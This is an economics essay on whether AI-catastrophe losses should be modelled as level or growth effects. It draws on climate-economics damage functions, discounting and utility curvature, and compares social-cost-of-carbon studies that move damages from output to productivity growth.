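# Growth effects and level effects in cost-benefit analysis of AI risk

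## The question and the tools for weighing a future loss

Cost-benefit analysis of AI risk compares the cost of making AI safer with the expected loss from the catastrophes that the spending might prevent. The expected loss depends on the probability of a catastrophe and its size. The size is hard to estimate because much of it depends on how the economy fares in the decades after the event.

A warmer climate might lower output, which climate economists call a *level effect*, or it might lower the rate at which output grows, which they call a *growth effect*. Their estimates of the harm can be several times larger when they assume that warming slows growth. Anyone who puts a price on an AI catastrophe has to make a similar assumption, and climate economists have worked on the problem for longer.

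### One disaster and three possible futures

Suppose an AI system, through misuse or loss of control, disables power grids and payment networks around the world, and output that year is a fifth lower than it would have been. Without the disaster, output would have grown by 2% a year.

Output could return to its old path within a decade as firms repair the grids and run their plants harder, which is a *temporary loss*. It could also stay a fifth below that path for good while growth returns to 2%, which is a *lasting level loss*. Or growth itself could stay lower, say at 1.5%, because the disaster has damaged whatever produces new technology. This is a *lasting growth loss*, and the gap to the old path keeps widening.

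| Output (100 = no disaster, year 0) | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 100 | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| Temporary loss | 80 | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| Lasting level loss | 80 | 98 | 215 | 580 |
| Lasting growth loss | 80 | 93 | 168 | 355 |

These figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. In the year of the disaster all three damaged economies look alike, so we can't tell from the size of the initial fall which path the world is on. After ten years the economy with the level loss is only about 5% larger than the one with the growth loss. After a century it is over 60% larger.

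In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes a delay, which shifts the whole future path later by a fixed time, from a slow-down, which stretches the path out over time. Ord's curves show the value humanity achieves at each moment rather than output, but the distinction also applies to a steadily growing economy. An economy that stays a fifth below a path growing at 2% a year is always about eleven years behind it. An economy that grows at 1.5% instead takes about a third longer to double, so it falls further behind each year.

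*The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) sets out four hypotheses about output after a natural disaster. Under "creative destruction", rebuilding, aid and innovation make the economy grow faster than before. Under "build back better", output dips and then passes its old trend because modern equipment replaces outdated equipment. Under "recovery to trend", the loss is temporary, and output grows unusually fast until it returns to its old trend. Under "no recovery", output stays below its old trend, which is a lasting level loss. This can happen when people rebuild their homes with money that would otherwise have gone into productive investment.

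### Damage functions

A *damage function* is the rule in an economic model that turns a harm into a loss of output, growth or lives. In climate models, it turns warming into an economic loss. *Projecting the Impact of Rising Temperatures* (Casey, Fried and Goode, 2022) reports that standard models have a loss of about 2% of output for 3°C of warming. *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) cites a more recent estimate of 1.6%.

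The *damage channel* is the part of the model where the harm enters: current output, productivity growth, capital, population or survival. Climate-economy models have almost always used current output. One study applied the damage to growth instead. *The economic cost of climate change*, an article in The Conversation by one of the study's co-authors, reports that this made the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, several times larger.

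Casey and colleagues write both kinds of damage into one simple growth model. The damage falls on productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. Call productivity A, temperature T and the normal growth rate g:

A(t) = D_level(T(t)) × Ã(t)

Ã(t+1) = (1 + g + D_growth(T(t+1))) × Ã(t)

Here Ã is the part of productivity that carries over from one year to the next. The level function D_level is a number between 0 and 1. If it equals 0.98, productivity is 2% lower for as long as the heat lasts. The growth function D_growth adds to the growth rate or subtracts from it. A value of −0.005 lowers growth by half a percentage point each year, and because Ã carries over, the damage accumulates.

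### Two meanings of "growth effect"

If the temperature rises for one year and then returns to normal, D_level returns to 1 and productivity recovers. D_growth also returns to zero, so growth resumes at its old rate, but from a lower Ã. One hot year with a growth effect therefore leaves the economy permanently below its old path, which is a *level* loss. Growth stays low only if the heat persists.

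| | Damage acts on the level | Damage acts on growth |
|---|---|---|
| One hot year | Temporary loss | Lasting level loss |
| Permanent warming | Lasting level loss | Lasting growth loss |

Much of the confusion in the literature comes from people reading different rows of this table. Economists who study yearly weather shocks work in the top row. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year, but a hot year cuts growth to 1%. If growth then rises to 3% the next year, output returns to its previous path. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, treat such a reversal as the sign of a level effect. If growth only returns to 2%, output stays about 1% below that path, and the researchers report a growth effect, even though growth was abnormal for only one year. Casey and colleagues instead define both terms by the response to a one-time, permanent rise in temperature,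 so for them a growth effect means that growth never returns to its old rate.

Nath and colleagues give another reason why a country's loss might fall between a pure level effect and a pure growth effect. In their model, a country builds partly on its own past technology and partly on technology from the world's leading economies. A country that relies entirely on the leaders recovers quickly from a temporary shock but suffers a lasting level loss from a permanent one. A country that develops alone suffers a lasting level loss from a temporary shock and a lasting growth loss from a permanent one. In the mixed case, a permanent shock slows growth for years and eventually leaves a level loss larger than the initial one. Recovery depends on other countries that kept advancing, and a worldwide disaster might leave no such countries.

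Economists could call the same one-off AI catastrophe a level effect or a growth effect. If world output drops by a fifth and never recovers the loss, a modeller of permanent warming would call this a level effect because long-run growth is unchanged. An economist who studies weather shocks would call it a growth effect because the lost growth never came back. The terms "lasting level loss" and "lasting growth loss" avoid this ambiguity because they describe the path of output, whatever the kind of shock. The distinction matters when borrowing numbers from climate economics, because warming lasts and can reduce growth every year, while a single disaster does so only if it leaves behind something that keeps growth down.

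Slow growth after a disaster does not prove a lasting growth loss either. In the model of Casey and colleagues, a permanent fall in productivity also lowers investment, so the capital stock drifts onto a lower path and output grows slowly for several years before the old growth rate returns. Level losses can also add up. Hsiang and Jina point out that if incomes do not recover from storms, a region hit repeatedly will have lower average growth, even though each storm lowers output only once. A 1% loss every ten years lowers average annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Repeated smaller AI accidents would have the same effect if the economy never recovered from any of them.

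### Adding up losses across time

Economists value a dollar in fifty years at less than a dollar today. The *present value* of a later sum is the amount that would be worth as much today. At 3% interest, $100 in fifty years has a present value of about $23. Ord gives four reasons for this discounting. Money can earn a return in the meantime. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. They may also not be alive to receive it. The fourth reason is a pure preference for having good things sooner.

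*Pure time preference*, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. At a ρ of 1%, wellbeing fifty years from now counts about 61% as much as wellbeing today, and at 5% only about 9%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) multiplies future wellbeing by 0.99 for each year of delay, which is a ρ of roughly 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) tries values from 0.2% to 5%.

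Ord sets ρ to zero. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations, and he thinks there are strong moral grounds for treating people equally regardless of when they live. He concedes that, without discounting, a comparison between two policies can depend mainly on assumptions about the very distant future, which are often unreliable. Heavy discounting makes those assumptions nearly irrelevant, along with the long-run effects that somebody might want to study.

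*Curvature of utility*, written γ, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half at γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and by three quarters at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner use the standard formula

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

with consumption C counted in multiples of bare subsistence and γ between 0.7 and 2. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no upper limit. Above 1 it has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). At γ = 2 the ceiling is 1, and a person who consumes ten times the subsistence amount already enjoys 0.9. All further growth, however fast, can add only the last tenth.

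Comparing lives with output also requires putting a monetary value on lives. The *value of a statistical life* is the amount implied by what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policy usually uses a round figure of about $10 million, and Jones uses the same figure for AI. Agencies adjust their own figures for changes in prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

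With these tools an economist can calculate the *total loss* from a disaster, which is the discounted sum of its welfare losses. This loss is measured either in years of present consumption or as a share of consumption given up for ever. If consumption is a fifth lower for one year, the loss is 0.2 years of present consumption, ignoring the curvature of utility. If consumption stays a fifth below its old path for ever, the loss is by definition 20% of consumption given up for ever.

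### Extinction, survivable disaster and a worse path

The power-grid disaster is only one of the things people mean by AI risk. Humanity could die out. It could survive a disaster that leaves its economy damaged. Or it could continue indefinitely on a much worse path than it might have had, perhaps without any single disaster that marks the change.

The term "existential risk" does not cleanly separate these outcomes. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction or another similarly bad, irreversible outcome. Growiec and Prettner's probability of "doom" likewise includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that the term blurs the difference between shortening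 the future, as extinction does, and lowering its average value, as a permanently worse path does.

The line between a survivable disaster and a permanently worse path is also blurry. Growiec and Prettner consider, as one of several failures, an AI that runs the whole economy and one day stops working. People would have to rebuild with their own labour and recover what technology they could, possibly from a primitive state and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity's prospects would survive that.

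The climate economists' choice between modelling damage to output and damage to growth fits a survivable disaster best, because an economy remains afterwards, and its path can take any of the three shapes. The choice fits a permanently worse path less well, because output might grow quickly in a world where machines make the decisions and people get little of what the machines produce. A damage function that measures only total output would then show no loss.

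The choice between a growth effect and a level effect does not apply directly to extinction, because economists usually model extinction as a loss of life. Nobody would be left to produce anything, so the question of whether output recovers does not arise. Jones assumes a one-time risk that everybody dies at the end of a roughly ten-year period, and counts the years of life that people would lose. Growiec and Prettner multiply the wellbeing of each future year by the probability that humanity still exists. Growth still matters indirectly, because people lose more by dying if they would have become richer.

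### Why budgets depend on the answer

*Break-even spending* is the largest share of consumption worth spending each year for a given cut in risk. Suppose a ten-year safety programme lowers the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. If the total loss from the disaster would equal two years of present consumption, the programme is worth 0.02 years of consumption, or about 0.2% of consumption in each of the ten years. If the loss would equal ten years of consumption, the figure rises to about 1%. The two cases can have the same probability and the same initial fall in output, and differ only in how output changes afterwards.

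Governments may well use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis should guide public policy on catastrophes, including AI disasters. They reject the longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments. That argument rests on the value of the far future and would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. If a government takes their advice, a fivefold error in the assumed loss leads to a roughly fivefold error in what it is willing to spend.

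## How a loss of growth compounds, and how discounting and curvature shrink it

The present value of all future consumption depends on the gap between two rates. One is g, the rate at which consumption grows. The other is r, the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value because it comes later. If consumption starts at 1 and grows continuously, it reaches e^(gt) after t years, with a present value of e^(−(r−g)t). Adding up all future years gives

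present value = 1 / (r − g)

as long as r is larger than g. With r at 4% and g at 2%, the whole future is worth 50 years of present consumption.

A lasting level loss D multiplies every year's consumption by 1 − D. The present value falls to (1 − D)/(r − g), so the share lost is D, whatever the two rates are. A lasting growth loss κ lowers the growth rate to g − κ, and the present value falls to 1/(r − g + κ). The share lost is then

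1 − (r − g)/(r − g + κ) = κ / (r − g + κ)

If the discount rate r exceeds the growth rate g by 2 percentage points, permanently lowering growth by 0.1 percentage points reduces the present value of consumption by 0.1/2.1, or 4.8%. This is equivalent to losing 4.8% of consumption every year forever, about 48 times the loss from a permanent 0.1% drop in the level of consumption.

The multiple is large because the shortfall keeps growing. Consumption is 0.1% below its old path after one year, 1% after ten and about 5% after fifty. When future consumption is weighted by present value, it arrives on average 1/(r − g) years from now, which is 50 years here. The average shortfall is therefore close to 50 times κ.

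If consumption is 1% lower for one year and then recovers, people lose 0.01 years of present consumption. If it stays 1% below its earlier path forever, they lose 1% of 50 years of present consumption, or half a year. The permanent loss is larger by a factor of about 1/(r − g), which is again 50. A lasting loss of growth is in effect a new permanent level loss every year.

In the power-grid disaster, output first falls by a fifth. If consumption falls in proportion and r − g is 2%, the three futures cost the following:

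| After the initial fall of a fifth | Years of present consumption lost | Share of consumption lost for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Steady recovery over ten years | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| Lasting level loss | 10 | 20% |
| Lasting level loss, and growth of 1.5% instead of 2% | 18 | 36% |

Failing to recover makes the total loss from this disaster more than ten times as large. Slower growth on top of that does not quite double the total, because the level loss is already so large. A growth loss matters more, relative to the level loss, when the initial fall is small.

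All these results are sensitive to r − g, a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If growth is 1%, cutting r from 3% to 2% halves the difference and doubles the multiple from 50 to 100.

### The same losses in terms of welfare

The discount rate r combines pure time preference, ρ, with the effect of people getting richer, γg. *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta* (Prest, 2023) derives it as r = ρ + γg.

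A loss that is a fixed share of consumption also grows at rate g in absolute terms. Prest's formula therefore discounts it at only ρ + (γ − 1)g, which is again r − g. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the growth term is zero and the discount rate is ρ.

To compare whole paths of consumption, Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, asks what uniform percentage change in consumption would make a person as well off on one path as on another. This is the "share of consumption given up for ever" used for total losses. Under logarithmic utility the calculation takes three steps:

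1. A growth loss κ lowers log consumption in year t by κt. Discounted at ρ and added up over all years, the welfare loss is κ/ρ².
2. Giving up a share λ of consumption for ever lowers log consumption by −ln(1 − λ) every year. The discounted sum is −ln(1 − λ)/ρ.
3. Setting the two equal gives λ = 1 − exp(−κ/ρ).

With κ at 0.1 percentage points and ρ at 1%, the loss is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5% of consumption for ever. For other values of γ the same steps give

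λ = 1 − [1 − (γ − 1)κ / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)]^(1/(γ−1))

At γ = 2 this simplifies to κ/(ρ + g). With 2% growth, the same loss of 0.1 points costs 0.1/3, or 3.3%, about two thirds less than at γ = 1.

Córdoba and Verdier (2005), in *On the Welfare Gains of Growth and Welfare Costs of Inequality*, make this calculation for a full percentage point of growth, assuming initial growth of 2.1% and a ρ of about 5%. Losing the point is equivalent to losing 17% of consumption at γ = 1, 13% at γ = 2, 8% at γ = 5 and 2.4% at γ = 20. Raising the curvature γ from 1 to 2 has a milder effect here because a ρ of 5% already removes most of the weight on the distant future.

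### Why curvature shrinks the loss, and when it doesn't

A growth loss does most of its damage late, when people are already rich. After a century of 2% growth, people consume 7.2 times as much as today, so losing 10% of their consumption then means losing 72% of today's level. Ignoring pure time preference, at γ = 1 each unit of consumption is worth 1/7.2 as much then as now, so the loss matters as much as losing 10% today. At γ = 2 each unit is worth about 1/52 as much, so the loss matters only as much as losing 1.4% today.

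This argument assumes that growth continues at close to its old rate. With ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, a disaster that ended growth would cost 86% of consumption at γ = 1 and 67% at γ = 2. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, a growth loss of three percentage points, the cost would be 95% at γ = 1. At γ = 2 it would be 100%, because people become poorer each year and discounting cannot offset the extra weight given to their losses. High curvature therefore lowers the estimated cost of a slight slowdown but raises that of a permanent decline.

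The ordinary present-value formula also fails for large losses, because it values every unit of consumption as though people were still on the old path. For the disaster that ends growth, at γ = 2, it gives 40% instead of 67%. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, point out that conventional cost-benefit analysis works only for projects too small to affect the economy as a whole. In one of their examples, with γ = 2, each of two catastrophes would halve future consumption. If only one of them threatens, people would give up 33% of consumption to avert it. If the other is going to happen anyway, they would give up 40%, because they expect to be poorer. To avert both, they would give up 60%, rather than the 80% obtained by doubling 40%.

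Uncertainty about growth offsets some of the shrinkage, because the future might turn out poorer than expected, and each lost unit of consumption would then matter more. In Prest's model, this uncertainty multiplies the weight of a loss that is a fixed share of consumption by exp(½(γ − 1)²σ²t²), where σ is the uncertainty about average growth over the whole period. With γ = 2 and σ at one percentage point, a loss a century from now counts 1.65 times as much as it would if growth were certain. At γ = 1 the factor is 1, because in a poorer future the loss shrinks in the same proportion as the value of each lost unit rises.

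The result depends on slow growth persisting from year to year. If growth varied independently each year, good and bad years would mostly cancel out over a century, and the same yearly uncertainty would add only about 0.5%. Prest thinks such independence is implausible, since it would make average growth over 300 years far easier to predict than growth next year.

### How long growth stays low

Growth might return to its old rate after N years. Consumption then stays below its old path by a fixed percentage, so the growth loss ends as a lasting level loss. In present-value terms the cost is

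[κ / (r − g + κ)] × [1 − e^(−(r−g+κ)N)]

The first bracket is the cost of a permanent growth loss, and the second is the part of it that people suffer when growth recovers after N years. For a growth loss of 0.1 points and an r − g of 2%:

| Years of slower growth | Share of consumption lost for ever | Multiple of a lasting 0.1% level loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90% | 9 |
| 50 | 3.1% | 31 |
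| 100 | 4.2% | 42 |
| For ever | 4.8% | 48 |

Growth lost in the first decades does the most damage, because later losses affect fewer years and those years are more heavily discounted. A slowdown lasting about 33 years does half the damage of a permanent one.

Estimates of the cost of business cycles also depend heavily on how long the effects of fluctuations last. Lucas estimates that removing all fluctuations of US consumption around its trend would be worth about 0.05% of consumption if the fluctuations are temporary. Barlevy (2005), in *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization*, surveys later estimates, including one of up to 1.8% when each shock to consumption is permanent and Barlevy's own of 7.5–8% when fluctuations lower long-run growth. These figures don't directly test the formula, because the first two measure people's dislike of risk and the studies assume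 different preferences.

### No time preference, and a limited horizon

The choice of γ becomes critical as ρ approaches zero. Under logarithmic utility, a growth loss of 0.1 points costs 9.5% of consumption at a ρ of 1% and 63% at a ρ of 0.1%. At a ρ of zero, people would give up almost everything to avoid even the slightest permanent slowdown. With γ = 2 and 2% growth, the cost at a ρ of zero is only κ/g, or 5%, because future people are richer and a given percentage loss of consumption reduces their welfare less.

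When γ is below 1, the sum of future wellbeing can be infinite. With γ = 0.7, the lowest value Growiec and Prettner use, and 2% growth forever, the sum is finite only if ρ is above 0.6%. A risk of extinction can also keep the sum finite, because a constant 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out has the same effect as adding 0.1 percentage points to ρ.

An economist can also stop counting at some date. *Modeling the Impact of Warming in Climate Change Economics* (Pindyck 2010) stops at 500 years, partly because so much else will have changed by then that the standard utility calculation may mean little. A budget office might stop at 40 years. An earlier cut-off greatly reduces the share of counted consumption lost to a growth loss, because the largest effects come later, but it leaves the share lost to a lasting level loss unchanged. Even with no discounting, the average year within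 a 40-year horizon is only 20 years away, so a growth loss can reduce counted consumption by at most about 20 times as much as a level loss of the same size.

The next table gives this multiple for a small growth loss, assuming 2% growth. Growth stays low forever in the first three columns of results and recovers after ten years in the last.

| ρ | γ | No cut-off | 100-year horizon | 40-year horizon | Growth recovers after 10 years, no cut-off |
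|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 500 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 45 | 33 | 17 | 9 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 42 | 19 | 10 |
| 1% | 2 | 33 | 28 | 16 | 9 |
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 8 |
| 5% | 2 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The multiple depends most on how many years growth stays low. It is about 1 if growth recovers after a year, whatever the other inputs, and can reach 500 if growth never recovers. For a permanent slowdown, ρ and the horizon can matter equally. Starting from 500, either raising ρ to 5% or counting only the first 40 years lowers the multiple to 20, while raising γ to 2 lowers it to 45. With a 40-year horizon and γ = 1, changing ρ only moves the multiple between 14 and 20. The philosophical dispute over ρ matters a great deal for a permanent slowdown but very little for a decade of lost growth.

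### The date at which the two losses match

So far the comparison has been between a growth loss of 0.1 percentage points a year and a level loss of 0.1%. The comparison changes greatly when researchers start, as they usually do, from an estimate of how much lower output will be at some date and then have to decide what happens before and after it.

Suppose a growth loss and an immediate level loss reduce consumption by the same amount in year M, relative to its old path. For small losses, the growth loss then costs 1/((r − g)M) times as much as the level loss. With r − g at 2%, it costs 50 times as much if the two match after one year, 5 times as much after ten years, the same after fifty, and half as much after a hundred. In the last case, the growth loss reduces consumption by less than the level loss in each of the first hundred years, and by more only afterwards, when losses are heavily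 discounted.

Pindyck finds this reversal in a climate model. He sets the level and growth versions of the damage function to produce the same loss after 100 years, and asks what share of consumption people would give up to prevent the warming. If 6°C of warming is certain, with ρ at zero, γ at 2 and growth at 2%, they would give up about 3% if the damage falls on the level and 2.2% if it falls on growth. The gap is narrower than the two-to-one ratio my simple formula suggests, because damage to the level also builds up gradually as the planet warms. When warming is uncertain and policy limits it to 3°C, people would give up more to avoid growth damage than level damage only if γ is below about 1.3.

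Guivarch and Pottier (2017), in *Climate Damage on Production or on Growth*, object to matching the two kinds of damage at any single date because this ignores the rest of the path. They instead match the total loss and ask which kind gives the higher social cost of carbon. Damage to growth that rises in proportion to warming gives the higher cost at γ = 1, while damage to output does at γ = 3. At γ = 2, which is higher depends on ρ. Curvature affects their results much more than ρ does, as expected from the formula for r − g. With 2% growth, raising γ by one raises r − g by as much as adding two percentage points to ρ, and they vary ρ only between 1% and 2%.

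The same objection applies to estimates of AI catastrophes. If an analyst estimates that output would be a fifth lower in the first year, also assuming slower growth can only increase the total loss. But if the analyst estimates that output would be a fifth lower after a century, the total loss is smaller if slower growth caused the gap than if output fell by a fifth at once.

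## What happened to the social cost of carbon when damages were moved to growth

In 2010 the US government set its official social cost of carbon using three economic models of climate change, including the economist William Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy). Several research groups have since altered DICE, or built similar models, so that warming reduces productivity growth. Their estimates of the social cost of carbon range from almost unchanged to thousands of times higher, and much of that spread comes from differences in the total damage they assumed.

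### Why growth continues in DICE however hot it gets

DICE treats the world as one economy. Moyer, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Impacts on Economic Growth as Drivers of Uncertainty*, set out the version that the government used. Call output Y, capital K, labour L and the share of output lost to warming D. Productivity A grows at a rate g_A that the modeller sets in advance:

Y(t) = (1 − D(t)) × A(t) × K(t)^0.3 × L(t)^0.7

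D(t) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.00284 × T(t)²)

A(t+1) = (1 + g_A(t)) × A(t)

Temperature T affects the economy only through damages D, which reduce output by about 1.8% at 2.5°C of warming and 9% at 6°C. T does not appear in the productivity equation, so technology improves at the same pace regardless of warming.

Warming can still slow growth a little, because the yearly loss increases as the planet warms and because lower output leaves less to save and invest. In the run that Moyer and colleagues describe, income per person in 2300 is 35 times its 2005 level without warming and 30 times with more than 6°C of warming. The 10% loss in that year would by itself reduce the figure to 31.5, so damage in all the earlier years accounts for only the remaining drop to 30.

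They then raised the loss at 2.5°C from 1.8% of output to 30%. By 2300 warming was destroying over 70% of output every year, but the economy still did not contract, because the growth that the modeller had assumed outweighed even these losses.

### Moving a share of the damage to productivity

Moyer and colleagues next let a fraction f of the damage fall on productivity:

A(t+1) = (1 − f × D(t)) × (1 + g_A(t)) × A(t)

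The rest falls on output, and they chose its size so that the combined loss in any single period is the same as in standard DICE. But productivity carries over from one period to the next. Suppose warming costs 4% of output and f is 5%. Productivity falls by only 0.2% in one step, but nothing restores it. With yearly steps, fifty years of this damage leaves productivity nearly 10% lower. Output is about 13% below its old path instead of 4%, even before counting the lost investment.

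The table gives their estimates of the social cost of carbon in 2010, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Share of damage moved to productivity | Fixed 3% discount rate | γ = 2, ρ = 1% | γ = 1, ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 16 | 210 |
| 1% | 51 | 22 | 440 |
| 5% | 110 | 54 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 160 | 130 | 2,200 |
| 25% | 250 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 320 | 100,000 | 8,000 |

Moyer and colleagues label the middle column with a ρ of 1%, but their text gives 1.5%. For the two columns on the right, they also let emissions fall when the economy shrinks and corrected how fast the oceans absorb carbon dioxide.

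A 5% share multiplies the cost by a little over three in the first two columns and by about six in the last. With larger shares the economy eventually shrinks, and the result depends heavily on how the modeller discounts. A fixed 3% rate discounts harm to people in 2300 as though they were rich, so even a 50% share raises the cost only about ninefold. At γ = 2 the discount rate turns negative once people become poorer each year, and the cost reaches $100,000 a tonne. That figure is partly an artefact of stopping the calculation in 2300, since a longer run would raise it further. Moyer and colleagues don't offer it as a guide to policy, and they point out that no sensible policymaker would use it if $100 a tonne could eliminate all emissions.

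A milder version uses Paul Romer's model of growth, in which some people invent and others manufacture. Warming lowers the output of both groups, so productivity grows at g_A × (1 − D) instead of g_A. Productivity can therefore stop growing but cannot fall. The social cost of carbon still rises from $34 to $160 at the fixed discount rate.

Dietz and Stern (2014), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, made a similar change to a later version of DICE. Productivity in their model depends partly on investment, because firms learn from one another as they invest. They assigned 5% of the damage to productivity and kept Nordhaus's usual preferences, with ρ at 1.5% and γ at 1.5. They searched for the path of emission cuts that maximises welfare. On that path the social cost of carbon equals the best carbon price.

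The carbon price for 2015 rises from $44 to $118 per tonne of carbon, or 2.7 times the standard figure. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, the unit most other studies use, it rises from about $12 to $32. The optimal cut in emissions that year rises from 16% to 27%. In another version, 30% of the damage destroys capital, which also slows learning, and the price is $76 per tonne of carbon, or 1.7 times the standard figure.

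The social cost of carbon can nearly triple even if people in the future are still far richer than today. Without any emission cuts, consumption per person in 2205 is more than 15 times its 2005 level in standard DICE, and 11.4 times when warming damages productivity.

The 5% is the weak point. Dietz and Stern acknowledge that economists lack the data to estimate it, though they call it relatively conservative because Moyer and colleagues had tried values from 1% to 100%. Using 1% or 10% instead gives a different factor, as the table shows.

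### Growth damage taken from historical data

Moore and Diaz (2015), in *Temperature impacts on economic growth warrant stringent mitigation policy*, put estimates of how temperature has affected countries' growth in the past into DICE, instead of assuming what share of damages falls on growth. A Stanford University press release about the paper, *Social cost of climate change too low, scientists say* (2015), gives their main result as $220 of damage per tonne of carbon dioxide, rather than $37.

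That sixfold difference does not isolate the effect of growth damage. The $37 is the US government's average across three models, while the $220 comes from a modified DICE alone. Besides letting warming affect growth, Moore and Diaz also allowed for adaptation and divided the world into a rich region and a poor one. Comparing their model with and without damage to productivity growth is cleaner, and according to Guivarch and Pottier gives a factor of 6.7 under their central assumptions.

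The higher cost would justify cutting emissions fast enough to keep warming to 2°C. Diaz cautioned that cuts this rapid might not be the best policy, because the model ignores the time it takes to develop and deploy low-carbon technology and any slowdown in growth that the cuts might cause. Diaz added that if poor countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer, delaying some of the cuts until those countries have developed further might be better.

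The result also depends on whether the historical estimates capture lasting damage to growth, which Guivarch and Pottier consider unsettled.

### What happens when the two versions start out equal

In *Optimal Carbon Abatement in a Stochastic Equilibrium Model with Climate Change*, Hambel, Kraft and Schwartz (2015) tried to make the growth damage equal in size to the output damage it was compared with, which Moore and Diaz did not. In their model, random shocks hit the climate and the economy, and warming can set off further warming. They started with damage to output, then chose the growth damage so that both versions gave similar paths of output. In the moderate case, the average loss in 2100 is identical in both versions.

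The moderate damage case follows Nordhaus and reduces output by about 9% at 6°C of warming. The matching growth damage lowers annual growth by 0.026 percentage points for each degree of warming. The severe case follows the economist Martin Weitzman and reduces output by about 50% at 6°C. Its matching growth damage is tiny at low levels of warming but rises steeply, reaching about 0.27 percentage points a year at 3°C.

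With moderate damage, the social cost of carbon in 2015 is $10.63 a tonne when warming reduces output and $11.12 when it reduces growth. With severe damage the figures are $18.07 and $42.86, so growth damage makes the cost 2.4 times as high.

Part of this factor comes from unusually high risk aversion, which makes people willing to pay a lot to avoid a persistent threat to growth. Hambel and colleagues use preferences that separate risk aversion from willingness to accept uneven consumption over time, which γ normally combines. Their main results set risk aversion at 10. At 1, which in their model is ordinary logarithmic utility, the severe case gives $11.74 for output damage and $18.73 for growth damage, a factor of 1.6. At 15, the factor is about 3.

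The gap in the severe case also closes by 2095, when the social cost of carbon is about $188 a tonne in both versions. In the version where warming threatens growth, people cut emissions earlier, and the planet has warmed by 1.4°C by then instead of 1.8°C.

Pindyck had reached a different conclusion, that the choice between the two kinds of damage makes no substantial difference to policy. He measures what people would pay to prevent a given amount of warming altogether, not the cost of one more tonne, and usually finds that they would pay less when the damage falls on growth. In his level version, warming multiplies consumption by exp(−b × T²). In his growth version, it lowers the growth rate by k × T. To make them comparable he sets

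k = 1.79 × b × T₁₀₀ / 100

where T₁₀₀ is the warming after 100 years. The factor 1.79 allows for the gradual rise in temperature before that date.

Pindyck's central value for b implies that 4°C of warming reduces consumption by 3%. The matching k is 0.0136 percentage points of growth per degree, so even 4°C would lower growth only from 2% to about 1.95%. He cites historical estimates by Dell, Jones and Olken that imply a loss of about 0.3 points of world growth per degree, over twenty times as much. Moore and Diaz calibrated their model to later work by the same three economists. This difference in calibration probably explains much of the contrast between their sixfold increase and Pindyck's lower willingness to pay.

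His matching also holds only at 4°C, because he keeps the same k for other temperatures. If warming reaches 6°C after 100 years, the level version has removed 6.6% of consumption by then and the growth version only 4.4%. His figures for that case, 3% and 2.2% of consumption, therefore come from unequal losses. With the same preferences and a certain 4°C, his formulas give about 1.3% for level damage and 1.4% for growth damage, so growth damage now gives the higher figure, but the difference is trivial.

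When Pindyck makes warming uncertain, with an average of 3°C after a century, people with γ = 2 and no pure time preference (ρ = 0) would pay less than 1.5% of consumption whether the damage falls on the level or on growth. The choice matters more if he raises the average to 5°C. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, people would then pay over 4% to limit warming to 3°C if the damage falls on the level, and about 2.5% if it falls on growth. Pindyck still considers the growth version more realistic, because some losses, such as extinct species, are permanent, and money spent on adaptation is no longer available for research and investment.

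Hambel and colleagues dispute that the two versions lead to similar policy, even when damage is moderate. Median output in 2200 is about 8% lower in their growth version. If temperatures turn out unusually high by 2095, people stop emitting carbon dioxide in the level version but still emit 19 billion tonnes a year in the growth version. Damage in the level version depends on the current temperature, so cutting emissions reduces it sooner.

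### Holding the total loss equal

The studies disagree partly because each research group held a different quantity equal when it moved damages from the level of output to its growth. The next table lists the costs per tonne of carbon dioxide. Price years and discounting differ, so only the ratios are comparable across studies.

| Study | What stays equal | Damage to output | Damage to growth | Ratio |
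|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moyer and colleagues, 5% share, 3% discount rate | Direct loss in a single period | $34 | $110 | 3.2 |
| Dietz and Stern, 5% share | Direct loss in a single period | $12 | $32 | 2.7 |
| Moore and Diaz | Nothing | $37 | $220 | 5.9 |
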